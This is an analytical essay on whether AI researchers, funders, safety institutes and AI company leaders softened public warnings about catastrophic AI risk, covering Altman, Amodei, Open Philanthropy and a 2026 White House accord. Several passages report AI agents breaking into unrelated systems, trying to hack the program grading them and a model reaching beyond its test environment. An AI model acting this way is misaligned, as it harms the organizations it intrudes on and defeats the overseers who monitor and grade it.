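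The less charitable reading is that the authors replaced a frightening hazard with a respectable one to win over their colleagues. *01-21-2014 conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI strategy* (2014) also provides evidence for this reading. More than two years before the paper came out, the two discussed how to interest academics in AI safety. Steinhardt recommended talking about poorly engineered systems and the growing reliance on autonomous ones. He told Muehlhauser that "you don't need to persuade people of all your uncommon views" about self-improving AI. Muehlhauser had already drafted something in that style, but some people disliked it because they feared it would lead researchers to work on things that were hardly worth doing.

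So a future co-author had thought about the milder framing as a way to persuade people. In the same conversation, though, he said he didn't hold all of MIRI's views himself and still thought the problem really important, so he was recommending an argument he believed.

Amodei's position is less clear. He told Seth Baum, the podcast's interviewer, that he thought extreme scenarios might come eventually and that his difference with the people who focused on them was "more tactical". He explained this in terms of experiments, though the word could also suggest public relations. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) traces Amodei's interest in the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity to the 2013 discussion, and quotes him worrying in 2017 about an arms race between AI developers. This shows that he took the risk seriously, but not how likely he thought it was in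 2016. The same is true of Paul Christiano, another co-author, who later put the chance of doom at 50/50 shortly after AI reaches human level.

The milder framing was well received. Amodei was a little surprised that journalists understood the paper as practical engineering rather than an "alarmist" story about Terminator robots. Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries, said that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Even MIRI called it a "very promising" agenda, so its staff probably didn't think the paper avoided the problem.

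Both readings are probably partly right. There were scientific reasons for the framing of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and at least one author had noticed that it would also be better received. The evidence that fear drove the framing is weak, because an author can be glad to have avoided a bad reception without having written the paper to avoid it. Still, someone who read only the paper would have learned about accidents with vases and mops, but very little about why Bostrom was worried.

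### A funder's worries about publicity

Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, welcomed the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in the week it appeared. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, disclosed in a post of the same title that four of the paper's six authors were friends and technical advisors of the organisation (Karnofsky, 2016). He was then working out how to talk about AI risk in public.

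In January 2014, Yudkowsky remarked that he hadn't seen Karnofsky discuss existential risk on the record at any length. Karnofsky replied that he was interested in "GCRs", or global catastrophic risks, a broader category that includes disasters humanity would survive (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), in *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky*). In an email exchange early that year, he accepted that GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded, had been "somewhat tight-lipped and ambiguous" about the value of the far future (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014)). He denied that this was "for PR purposes" and said that his views were hard to convey. The denial is weak evidence, since people don't often volunteer that they were managing their image, but admitting the ambiguity makes him more believable.

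By May 2016 Karnofsky was much more open. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he defined "transformative AI" as AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. The term is neutral about whether the change would be good, but he was open about the danger. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he gave at least a 10% chance that such AI would arrive within 20 years, and he warned of "potentially globally catastrophic consequences" if people misused it or a major accident happened. He thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, but likely enough to matter given the stakes.

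In the same post he explained why he wanted to be careful with publicity. He thought that efforts to publicize AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage, which could lead governments to regulate too early or badly. AI researchers who opposed such regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks. He hoped to increase interest in reducing the risks "without causing people to view AI as more threatening than positive". His staff had spent part of the previous two months on a communications strategy.

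These posts are the clearest documentary evidence outside the companies that someone who took AI catastrophe seriously chose his public language partly to avoid causing alarm. He published his reasons at the time. He mostly feared bad policy and a backlash among researchers, rather than looking foolish himself. He also may not have softened anything in the posts, since he gave his probability and described the possible damage from misuse as "nearly limitless". He seems to have wanted a calm but complete statement.

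Karnofsky's staff also tested whether AI researchers were as dismissive as they had assumed. They requested 35 conversations with researchers they didn't know well, making a particular effort to include sceptics, and got 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and most people they talked to seemed broadly supportive. This hints at the pluralistic ignorance that Lewandowsky suspected among climate scientists, but the evidence is weak. Several prominent researchers whom the staff suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, and academics tend to be polite to a foundation that might fund them. Most of the 25 also hadn't thought about the subject much.

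Karnofsky worried in his posts that people paid to talk about the misuse of AI would have an incentive to "attract as much attention as possible", so he wanted to be careful about funding such work. The posts contain no instruction to grantees about wording, but a foundation that thinks this way can make a field more restrained by funding people who already write with restraint. Applicants may also read the posts and soften their own language to please the funder. Both effects are plausible but hard to prove. The posts show only the attitude that could have produced them, and proof would require rejected applications, correspondence or testimony from grantees.

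In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics alleged that this network was drawing policymakers' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from the harms AI was already doing, and perhaps steering them towards rules that would suit the largest AI companies.

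Open Philanthropy had listed its grants to Horizon on its own website, so the payments are not in dispute. The funder's stated purpose was to bring people with expertise in emerging technology into public service. The grants alone can't prove that the fellows changed what Congress worried about. Karnofsky had conceded in 2016 that he and his colleagues might be in an "echo chamber" with their advisors and the effective altruism community. That concession is a reason to take the critics' concern about influence seriously, but it isn't evidence that the funder was insincere about the danger.

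Bad press of this kind gives a funder a new reason to soften its public language. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and said the change reflected its growing work with other donors. Its AI programme, once called "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", is now called "Navigating Transformative AI". The new title puts less emphasis on danger, but it also covers a broader subject, and a title is very weak evidence that anyone feared seeming alarmist.

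### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Government institutes have less freedom to choose their words, because ministers can decide what they say. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. At the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President Vance said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He did not reject every safety concern, but he warned that large companies might ask for safety rules that mainly protected them from competition. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration.

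Three days later the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | "Safety" from the name; any focus on bias or free speech | "Safety" from the name and the stated mission |
| Kept | Tests for help with weapons and hacking; research on loss of control | Voluntary testing of companies' models for help with weapons and hacking |
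| Added | A team on criminal misuse, with the Home Office | Assessments of foreign AI; resistance to foreign rules on American companies |

When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, its work changed less than its name. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the work would not change, and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Its later activity mostly supports their claims. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control, and its staff continued to test whether models could evade oversight. "Security" isn't obviously a milder word than "safety" either, since it suggests terrorists and hostile states, though most ministers find those threats easier to discuss than an AI system that nobody can switch off.

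Officials had probably chosen the new name before Vance's speech, because three days is very little time to rename an institute, and the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day as the renaming. They could still have had the Trump administration in mind, since President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety on his first day in office in January. They could equally have wanted to match the government's new emphasis on economic growth, or to stay out of arguments about free speech. The timing fits all of these explanations, and any of them could be true without anyone at the institute having feared seeming alarmist.

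The American change went further. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used regulation and censorship "under the guise of national security", and his department told the renamed center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The department's examples included cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but not loss of control. Wired had reported in March that new instructions to the institute's outside research partners no longer mentioned "AI safety" and included a request to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

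These documents are strong evidence that political leaders changed the institute's language, but almost no evidence of what its scientists believed or feared. A scientist who stops writing "safety" because the commerce secretary has removed the word from her employer's name is following orders, whatever she thinks of the risk of catastrophe. The renamed center also kept working on safety. It went on testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes together with the British institute. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan that gave the center a part in research on making AI systems easier to understand and control, which safety researchers would have recognised as their own kind of work.

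## What AI companies have said as the political climate changed

When the Commerce Department removed the word "safety" from an institute's name, the institute's scientists had to accept it. Chief executives have more freedom to choose their words. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both talked publicly about the dangers of AI for about ten years, while the subject went from embarrassing to fashionable to politically unwelcome. Altman was bluntest at the start, when few respectable people shared their worry. If the two men had mainly feared looking foolish, they should have been mildest then.

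### Altman's warnings from 2015 to 2025

In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. In a second post, he called on governments to regulate the development of such machines. He was then running the start-up investor Y Combinator, and he co-founded OpenAI that December. The open letter from the Puerto Rico conference, published a month before his first post, had not mentioned extinction.

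Altman also said that year that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", according to the Future of Life Institute, which has compared how AI developers talk about extreme risks. People still quote the remark. The institute leaves out what he said next, that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was at least half joking, so the blog post is better evidence of what he believed.

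His and OpenAI's main statements since then have varied a good deal:

| When | Where | What Altman or OpenAI said |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | An interview | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" |
| 16 May 2023 | Senate hearing | The government should license the most capable models |
| 30 May 2023 | One-sentence statement | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority |
| May 2025 | Senate hearing | Requiring government approval would be "disastrous" |
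| June 2025 | Altman's blog | Living through the singularity will feel "impressive but manageable" |
| November 2025 | OpenAI's website | The risks of superintelligent systems are "potentially catastrophic" |
| September 2026 | Public remarks | AI companies need to slow down |

At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read the sentence from the 2015 blog post aloud. He guessed that Altman might have had jobs in mind, said job loss was his own biggest nightmare, and asked whether Altman shared the concern. Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, then told the senators he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear and that they ought to find out what was. Altman replied that his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world, and that if the technology went wrong, it could go quite wrong. Two weeks later he signed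 the statement on extinction.

Altman probably wasn't softening his position when he first answered about jobs, a nearer hazard than the far worse one Senator Blumenthal had just quoted him on. Blumenthal had steered him towards jobs, and the rest of his testimony makes little sense unless he feared something worse. He proposed a new federal agency to license the most capable models, with safety tests of, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, which would be unnecessary if unemployment were the worst risk.

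In 2025, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. This reversed the support for licensing he had expressed to another Senate committee in 2023, but he could have been just as worried about AI as before. A person who still thinks AI might kill everyone can oppose licensing because officials are slow or because Chinese companies might get ahead. The hearings also had different subjects, since the senators wanted to discuss rules for AI in 2023 and winning a race in 2025.

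Altman's June 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, is better evidence that he changed how he talked about the danger itself. He used "singularity" to mean the arrival of superintelligence, and he expected people to cope with it partly because society is "resilient, creative, and adapts quickly". He still listed alignment as a problem to solve. The Future of Life Institute fairly judged that he "appears to have tempered his warnings".

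It is harder to say why Altman sounded calmer. He may have had good reasons to worry less, since by then hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT and it had caused no catastrophe. He also had far more to lose. In 2015 he had no AI company, but by 2025 his company needed enormous sums for data centres, and in January of that year he had stood beside President Trump at the White House to announce a venture to build them. Fear of ridicule fits the timing least well, because by 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of other experts had said publicly that AI might cause human extinction, so Altman would have been much less alone in saying so than in 2015. He has not said that he toned anything down, and without an admission or private messages from the same months, nobody can tell how much of the change came from his beliefs and how much from business and politics.

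OpenAI's statement of November 2025 suggests that politics is not the whole explanation. The same president was in office, and a White House adviser had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering weeks before. Yet OpenAI wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". It also wrote that safety research could inform decisions about "whether the whole field should slow development" as companies got closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. OpenAI evidently thought it could use the word "catastrophic" in that climate, though it put the "enormous" upsides first and did not propose slowing down.

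By September 2026 Altman agreed with Amodei that development needed to slow. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) reports that he used the moment to say OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year. He later said the sale would wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions", as *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports. On the day that article describes, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed warnings from inside the company months before the first of the hacking incidents.

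Altman had new evidence by then, because some of the models that had hacked into other organizations were OpenAI's. But a rival had also spoken first, the public was alarmed, and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed an appeal to prepare for a slowdown. Altman would have become blunter that month whether he was sincere or calculating. Delaying the share sale was a more expensive gesture than agreeing with Amodei, although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it had another possible source of money.

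### Why Amodei disliked the language of prophecy

Amodei has explained his choice of tone more fully than any other head of an AI company. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about how AI might cure diseases, reduce poverty and strengthen democracy. He began with why he and Anthropic had said little about these benefits and would probably keep talking mostly about risks.

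One of his reasons was that he thought market forces would deliver most of the benefits anyway, while people's choices could greatly change the risks. He also thought a company praising its own technology sounds like a propagandist. He was put off by people who talk about the future of AI as if they were prophets leading everyone to salvation, and he thought it dangerous to see technological goals in religious terms. Finally, he thought a science-fiction tone, with its uploaded minds and space travel, made people take claims about AI less seriously, even when the claims might be true.

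Amodei gave these as reasons for being careful when describing a wonderful future, not for playing down danger. In the same essay, he wrote that most people underestimate how bad the risks could be. But in his point about science fiction, he openly admitted that he chose his tone partly to be believed, and fifteen months later he applied the same reasoning to risk.

### Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering

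In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay in which he admitted to being afraid of the technology he was helping to build. David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's "AI czar", responded on X by accusing Anthropic of a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture, in which it used fear-mongering to shape regulation to its own advantage. He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups.

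Amodei replied a week later in a statement about Anthropic's commitment to American leadership in AI. He cited the company's work for the Defense Department and praised a recent comment by Vice President Vance about the uses of AI in medicine. On start-ups, he noted that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted smaller companies. He wrote that Anthropic stood for "human progress, not peril" and for "speaking honestly about risks and benefits", as the Future of Life Institute records.

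The reply was conciliatory, and its emphasis on shared goals suggests that Amodei cared about the administration's goodwill. But he continued to defend the California law and oppose a ban on state regulation, the positions that had annoyed Sacks.

### "Avoid doomerism"

*The Adolescence of Technology* appeared three months after this exchange, and its first piece of advice on discussing risk was to "avoid doomerism". Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. These voices used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought it was foreseeable that this would provoke a backlash and polarize the issue. In his view, politicians in 2025 and 2026 focused mostly on AI's opportunities, although the real danger was considerably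 closer than in 2023.

Amodei had already objected to religious and science-fiction language in the 2024 essay, a month before Trump won the election, so the objection did not begin as a concession to Sacks. Political pressure may still have made him keener to repeat it.

Amodei's explanation of the backlash is less convincing. Sensational accounts may have annoyed people, but Vance complained in Paris that large companies might ask for rules that protected them from competition. Newsom vetoed California's earlier safety bill, SB 1047, after heavy lobbying by companies and investors with money at stake. Worries about China and a change of president would probably have shifted Washington's focus to AI's opportunities even if everybody had written about the risks in measured language. Amodei himself also signed the statement on extinction, one of the most famous alarming sentences of 2023.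 The experiments with partisan scientists found that polarized audiences do punish speakers, but nobody has shown that milder language in 2023 would have prevented the polarization.

The essay is the most likely example of softening in Amodei's published work. He told readers that nothing in it was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". Yet he had estimated the risk at 10% to 25% in 2023, and in September 2025, four months before the essay, he told an audience in Washington that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly. Readers of only the introduction would learn, correctly, that the risks might never materialize, but not that Amodei thought the chance of disaster was perhaps one in four.

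He softened the essay, but he was hardly hiding the number, which he had given publicly more than once. He also published his reason at the time, which makes his motive clearer than in most cases. He wanted a case for caution that was "well equipped to survive changing tides", and he wrote that treating no action as too extreme "simply leads to backlash". Like Holden Karnofsky ten years earlier, he mainly feared that alarming talk would hurt the cause.

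A warning can be both sober and specific. In July 2023, Amodei warned Congress that AI could help people create biological weapons within two to three years. By 2025, developers could no longer rule this out with their own tests. His warning was specific enough for politicians to check, unlike a general prophecy of doom.

### New evidence in September 2026

Amodei's tone changed again in September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. He wrote that Anthropic's advocacy "gets us accused of hype, “doomerism”, or regulatory capture", and treated this as something the company had long been willing to tolerate. In January he had used "doomerism" himself to describe a mistake other people made, but here he put the word in quotation marks and presented it as an accusation against Anthropic.

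He gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next AI. He thought this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. The attack did little damage, but it prompted him to warn that AI agents might soon seize the whole internet. He thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could do this with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

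His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not anyone else did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

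He also argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, which left safety researchers little to study. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he wrote, were an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. The argument has merit, but it also conveniently justifies his not having signed the pause letter. The extra months could have been used to write safety protocols and laws as well as to run experiments, as the letter had proposed.

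There is good evidence that his belief had really changed. In January, six months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, he had written that "much more significant action" might become warranted if stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger emerged. When such evidence arrived, he asked for more significant action. Political fashion alone also doesn't explain the timing well, because the president still opposed slowing down.

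Between 2024 and 2026, he changed his view of how soon the danger might come and what people should do about it. He offered no new probability of catastrophe, and his old one was already high. In the January essay, at least, he deliberately gave a restrained account of a danger he already took seriously.

Some restraint remained even in September. According to Olson, Amodei told television interviewers that weekend that he agreed with Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". But when Amodei explained his worries in the essay, he wrote about a botnet and gave the damage in dollars, adding that the scale would increase from there if AI became more powerful without guardrails. The botnet is easier to picture and to defend with evidence, but it is a much smaller disaster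 than the one he had agreed was possible.

### Critics who wanted him to stop, and critics who wanted him to stop talking

Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, thought the warning was far too weak for the danger it described. She argued that if Amodei truly agreed with Coxon, he would halt Anthropic's most advanced research, especially any work on agents that build their own successors. She noted that leading biologists had called a voluntary moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments in 1974. She also thought Anthropic could make plenty of money by helping businesses use the models it already had.

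Olson also wrote of Amodei's "tendency to exaggerate", citing his warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs. He had made that prediction in 2025 and given it up to five years, so it was too early to call it an exaggeration. But her two complaints can both be right, since he might overstate what AI will do to office workers and still ask for too little to prevent a catastrophe.

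In posts collected in TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026), Trump accused Amodei of "pretending to be a perfect little angel" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart, (High IQ) President". He argued that restrictions would only help Chinese companies. Although rivalry with China made American warnings about AI seem unpatriotic in Washington, China's foreign ministry was also dismissing such fears and complaining about "fear-mongering".

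Sacks, who had left his post as czar but still advised Trump, told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The resignation and Amodei's essay came only days apart, which could equally mean that the two were coordinated or that Amodei was hurrying to answer an embarrassing public criticism from one of his own researchers.

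Sacks also had a better argument. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told the companies to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return. He preferred disciplining them through product liability, which lets people sue for harm a product causes, to requiring government approval. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, sided with him on the conservative site Townhall.

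Sacks and Olson disagreed about whether the danger was real, but they challenged Amodei in nearly the same way, saying that if he believed it was, he should stop without waiting for Washington. He answered that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less careful ones, and that companies can't easily agree to slow down without legal help. That answer is reasonable for the industry as a whole but less persuasive about particular experiments that Anthropic could postpone by itself. Liability suits someone who expects AI to cause ordinary accidents, but it gives a company much less reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over, because the company can't pay more than it has.

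### What the White House accord asks for

Two weeks after calling the fears a hoax, Trump invited the companies' leaders to Washington. On 29 September he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for that company. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). He signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to use it.

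The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
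- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The commitments are voluntary. Trump compared the document to a constitution and called the commitments "morally binding", a phrase that also appears in the CBS News headline *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*.

Basu, writing for Axios, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord's text doesn't show the companies promising to project optimism, which would have been the clearest case on record of a government getting AI companies to soften their language. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through the text almost clause by clause, and no clause in that account concerns what the companies may say about risk. The nearest wording is in the opening,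 where the signatories say they want "to build a positive future for the American people and the world", but most official documents open with similar phrases.

"Police yourselves" is a fair summary of the four layers, but "press ahead" is fair only in that the companies did not agree to slow down. PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026) reports that several of the executives in the room had been asking for a slowdown. Basu was probably describing the mood of the occasion, at which Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned". The executives may well have understood that the president wanted them to be cheerful. An unwritten expectation like that could soften what people say as much as a written clause could, but it would not appear in the document, so the evidence has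 to come from how the executives talked afterwards.

The accord is mild in another way, because its signatories acknowledge a problem without saying how bad it could get. They mention cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, and they describe the goal as making sure that the technology operates "as intended". One reason is that the document needed the signatures of Amodei, who had just warned of a captured internet; Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had spent years playing down such fears; and a president who had called them a hoax. The open letter of 2015 was mild for much the same reason.

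Amodei was included even though his warnings had lost him the president's goodwill, if he ever had it, and Axios described him as a bogeyman to Trump's supporters. With the public alarmed and several companies reporting that their models had broken into other people's systems, the White House apparently preferred having him sign to leaving him out.

### The companies' language since the accord

Amodei kept speaking out, telling reporters on the day that the accord was only "a start". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of frontier development in general. In September he had asked mainly for coordination. Now he was asking Congress to limit how fast his own company could work, even though he had promised to press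 ahead.

His description of the danger, however, became more hopeful. He opened with his early career in biology and his wish to find treatments for disease. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and wrote that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". He called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", while describing the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". In a footnote he applauded the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report incidents.

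The remark about dice is consistent with his earlier estimate of 10% to 25%. An estimate of the chance of disaster can account for how badly people are likely to choose, and it should fall if they choose better. But the remark and the estimate leave very different impressions. A reader of the November essay is likely to come away thinking mainly that the problem can be solved.

He may have adopted the warmer tone for political reasons, since he was now asking for laws from politicians who disliked gloom. He may also have had business reasons, because Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public only weeks before. Or he may have thought a message about danger works better with a remedy attached, as the research on fear appeals suggests. He described the danger more gently but made a tougher demand, nearly the reverse of what the signatories of the extinction statement did in 2023.

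The White House changed its language too. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reports that the accord's signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. The administration had earlier removed "safety" from an institute's name, but was evidently willing to use the word again when it referred to audits arranged by companies rather than new regulation.

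### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google's executives responded differently to the same change in political climate. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2023 that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. In 2025, after the mood in Washington had changed, he compared AI to nuclear energy and said it "could also be terribly destructive". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the Paris summit that year that "the biggest risk could be missing out". The two men's jobs and beliefs are a more likely cause of this difference than the political climate, which they shared. Pichai, for example, answers to the shareholders of a listed company.

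Google DeepMind has also written more about extreme risks in its technical documents than in its publicity. In 2025 it twice updated its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it tests for and responds to dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute notes that the updates took more account of rogue AI. Few members of the public read such frameworks, so the company may be telling experts more than it tells everyone else, or it may just be putting technical detail where it normally goes.

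Meta is a useful comparison because its leaders mostly sounded unworried whatever the political climate. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called concern about existential risk "complete B.S." in 2024. Zuckerberg said he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company getting hold of very powerful AI, and described deception by AI as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks". There is no sign that either man privately thought otherwise, so their reassurances seem to reflect real doubt about the risk, though they also suited Meta's business. By September 2026, however, Meta had reported that one of its models had reached beyond its test environment, and Zuckerberg had signed an accord committing the company to monitor alignment.

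Elon Musk has changed his language less than most, perhaps partly because he is rich enough not to need anyone's approval. He called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, told senators in 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero", put the chance of AI going bad at 10% to 20% in 2024, and said in 2025 that AI would eventually be in charge. Despite these warnings, he is building AI himself through his company xAI, which publishes little about extreme risks.

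### How many companies mention the risks at all

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, estimated that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies did not publicly acknowledge any risk from AI, from fraud to extinction. They selected the 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They gathered 539 documents for these 200 companies, including an annual report for each. They used a language model to compare passages about AI with a list of 24 risks, and people checked every result. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognized that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

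Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged nothing. For the overall estimate to reach 62%, the figure among the smaller 900 must be about 65%, since

0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 65% ≈ 62%.

That second figure comes from a sample of only 100 companies, so the 95% confidence interval for the whole is fairly wide, from 54% to 70%. The team also emailed 173 of the companies to ask for corrections or missing documents, and 16 replied.

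Not all of this silence is softening. A supermarket chain that doesn't discuss AI in its annual report may have nothing to hide, and may not have thought about the subject. The silence of companies that build general-purpose AI is more telling. Of these, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Almost no company of any kind acknowledged dangerous capabilities, which experts had judged to be among the most severe risks. So developers were willing to publish bad news about AI, but mostly about familiar risks.

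Fear of seeming alarmist could produce that pattern. Legal risk could too, because companies in many countries can already be sued for discrimination, while no one has yet won a lawsuit over an AI takeover. Some of the developers may also have considered misalignment speculative when the team collected most of the documents, in January and February 2026, months before the hacking incidents became public. Repeating the study would show whether those incidents changed what companies disclose.

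Saeri and colleagues sampled only companies with publicly traded shares, so they missed OpenAI and Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute covered both in its comparison of eight developers, which it last updated in late 2025. It collected public statements and judged how often each company and its leaders talked about extreme risks:

| Developer | In company communications | By its leaders |
|---|---|---|
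| Anthropic | Regularly | Regularly |
| OpenAI | Sometimes | Sometimes, with Altman more optimistic than before |
| Google DeepMind | Rarely | Regularly, unlike the leaders of Google |
| Meta | Rarely | Rarely |
| xAI | Not at all | Often by Musk |
| DeepSeek | Little, but increasingly | Not by the chief executive |
| Z.ai | Not at all | Increasingly |
| Alibaba Cloud | Rarely | Rarely |

The institute organised the pause letter and wants companies to talk about these risks, so it is hardly neutral. It also selected quotations, whereas Saeri's team used counts. Its treatment of Altman's joke is a reason to check the quotations. The broad ranking is still believable because anyone can look up the statements and because the differences between companies such as Anthropic and Meta are large.

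DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the only company on the list with a documented reason for saying little. According to a Reuters report that the institute cites, the authorities in Beijing told it not to talk to the media without approval. Its researcher Chen Deli still told a state-backed conference in November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's overall effect on society and that AI would "shake society to its core".

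## Private worry and public silence

Beijing ordered DeepSeek to keep quiet, but most AI researchers have never received such an order. Groups can stay quiet without one, even about a danger that most of their members see. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how this happens.

### The smoke-filled room

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked students to fill in a questionnaire and piped white smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups, though it became thick enough to make them cough. Of the students who sat with two actors pretending not to care, 10% reported it.

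At least one person raised the alarm in 38% of the groups of three. If each member had been as likely to act as a student sitting alone (75%), the rate would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

Each student may have sat still to avoid looking frightened in front of others who were doing the same, or may have taken the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. The experimenters preferred the second explanation, and students who stayed tended to say that what they saw probably wasn't smoke. Either explanation could apply to AI researchers. A confidential survey should find a lot of worry if they are hiding their fear, but little if their colleagues' silence has already reassured them.

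### Mistaken, pretending or under contract

Lewandowsky and his colleagues suspected climate scientists of pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. *Climate of silence* (Geiger and Swim, 2016) lists several examples. In the 1970s most white Americans favoured desegregation but thought most others opposed it, and university students have overestimated how much heavy drinking their fellow students approve of. To show pluralistic ignorance, a researcher has to measure both what people think and what they think others think.

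Preference falsification, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, means responding to social pressure by publicly stating a view one doesn't hold. It can happen even when people judge each other's views correctly. For example, everyone at a dictator's parade may know that everyone else is pretending too. An AI researcher would be doing the same if she privately expected a catastrophe but told a conference that the idea was ridiculous. She wouldn't be falsifying her view if she just didn't bring it up.

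Someone who has signed a promise not to criticise a former employer may know what she and her old colleagues think, and not pretend to think otherwise, but stay silent only because speaking would breach her contract.

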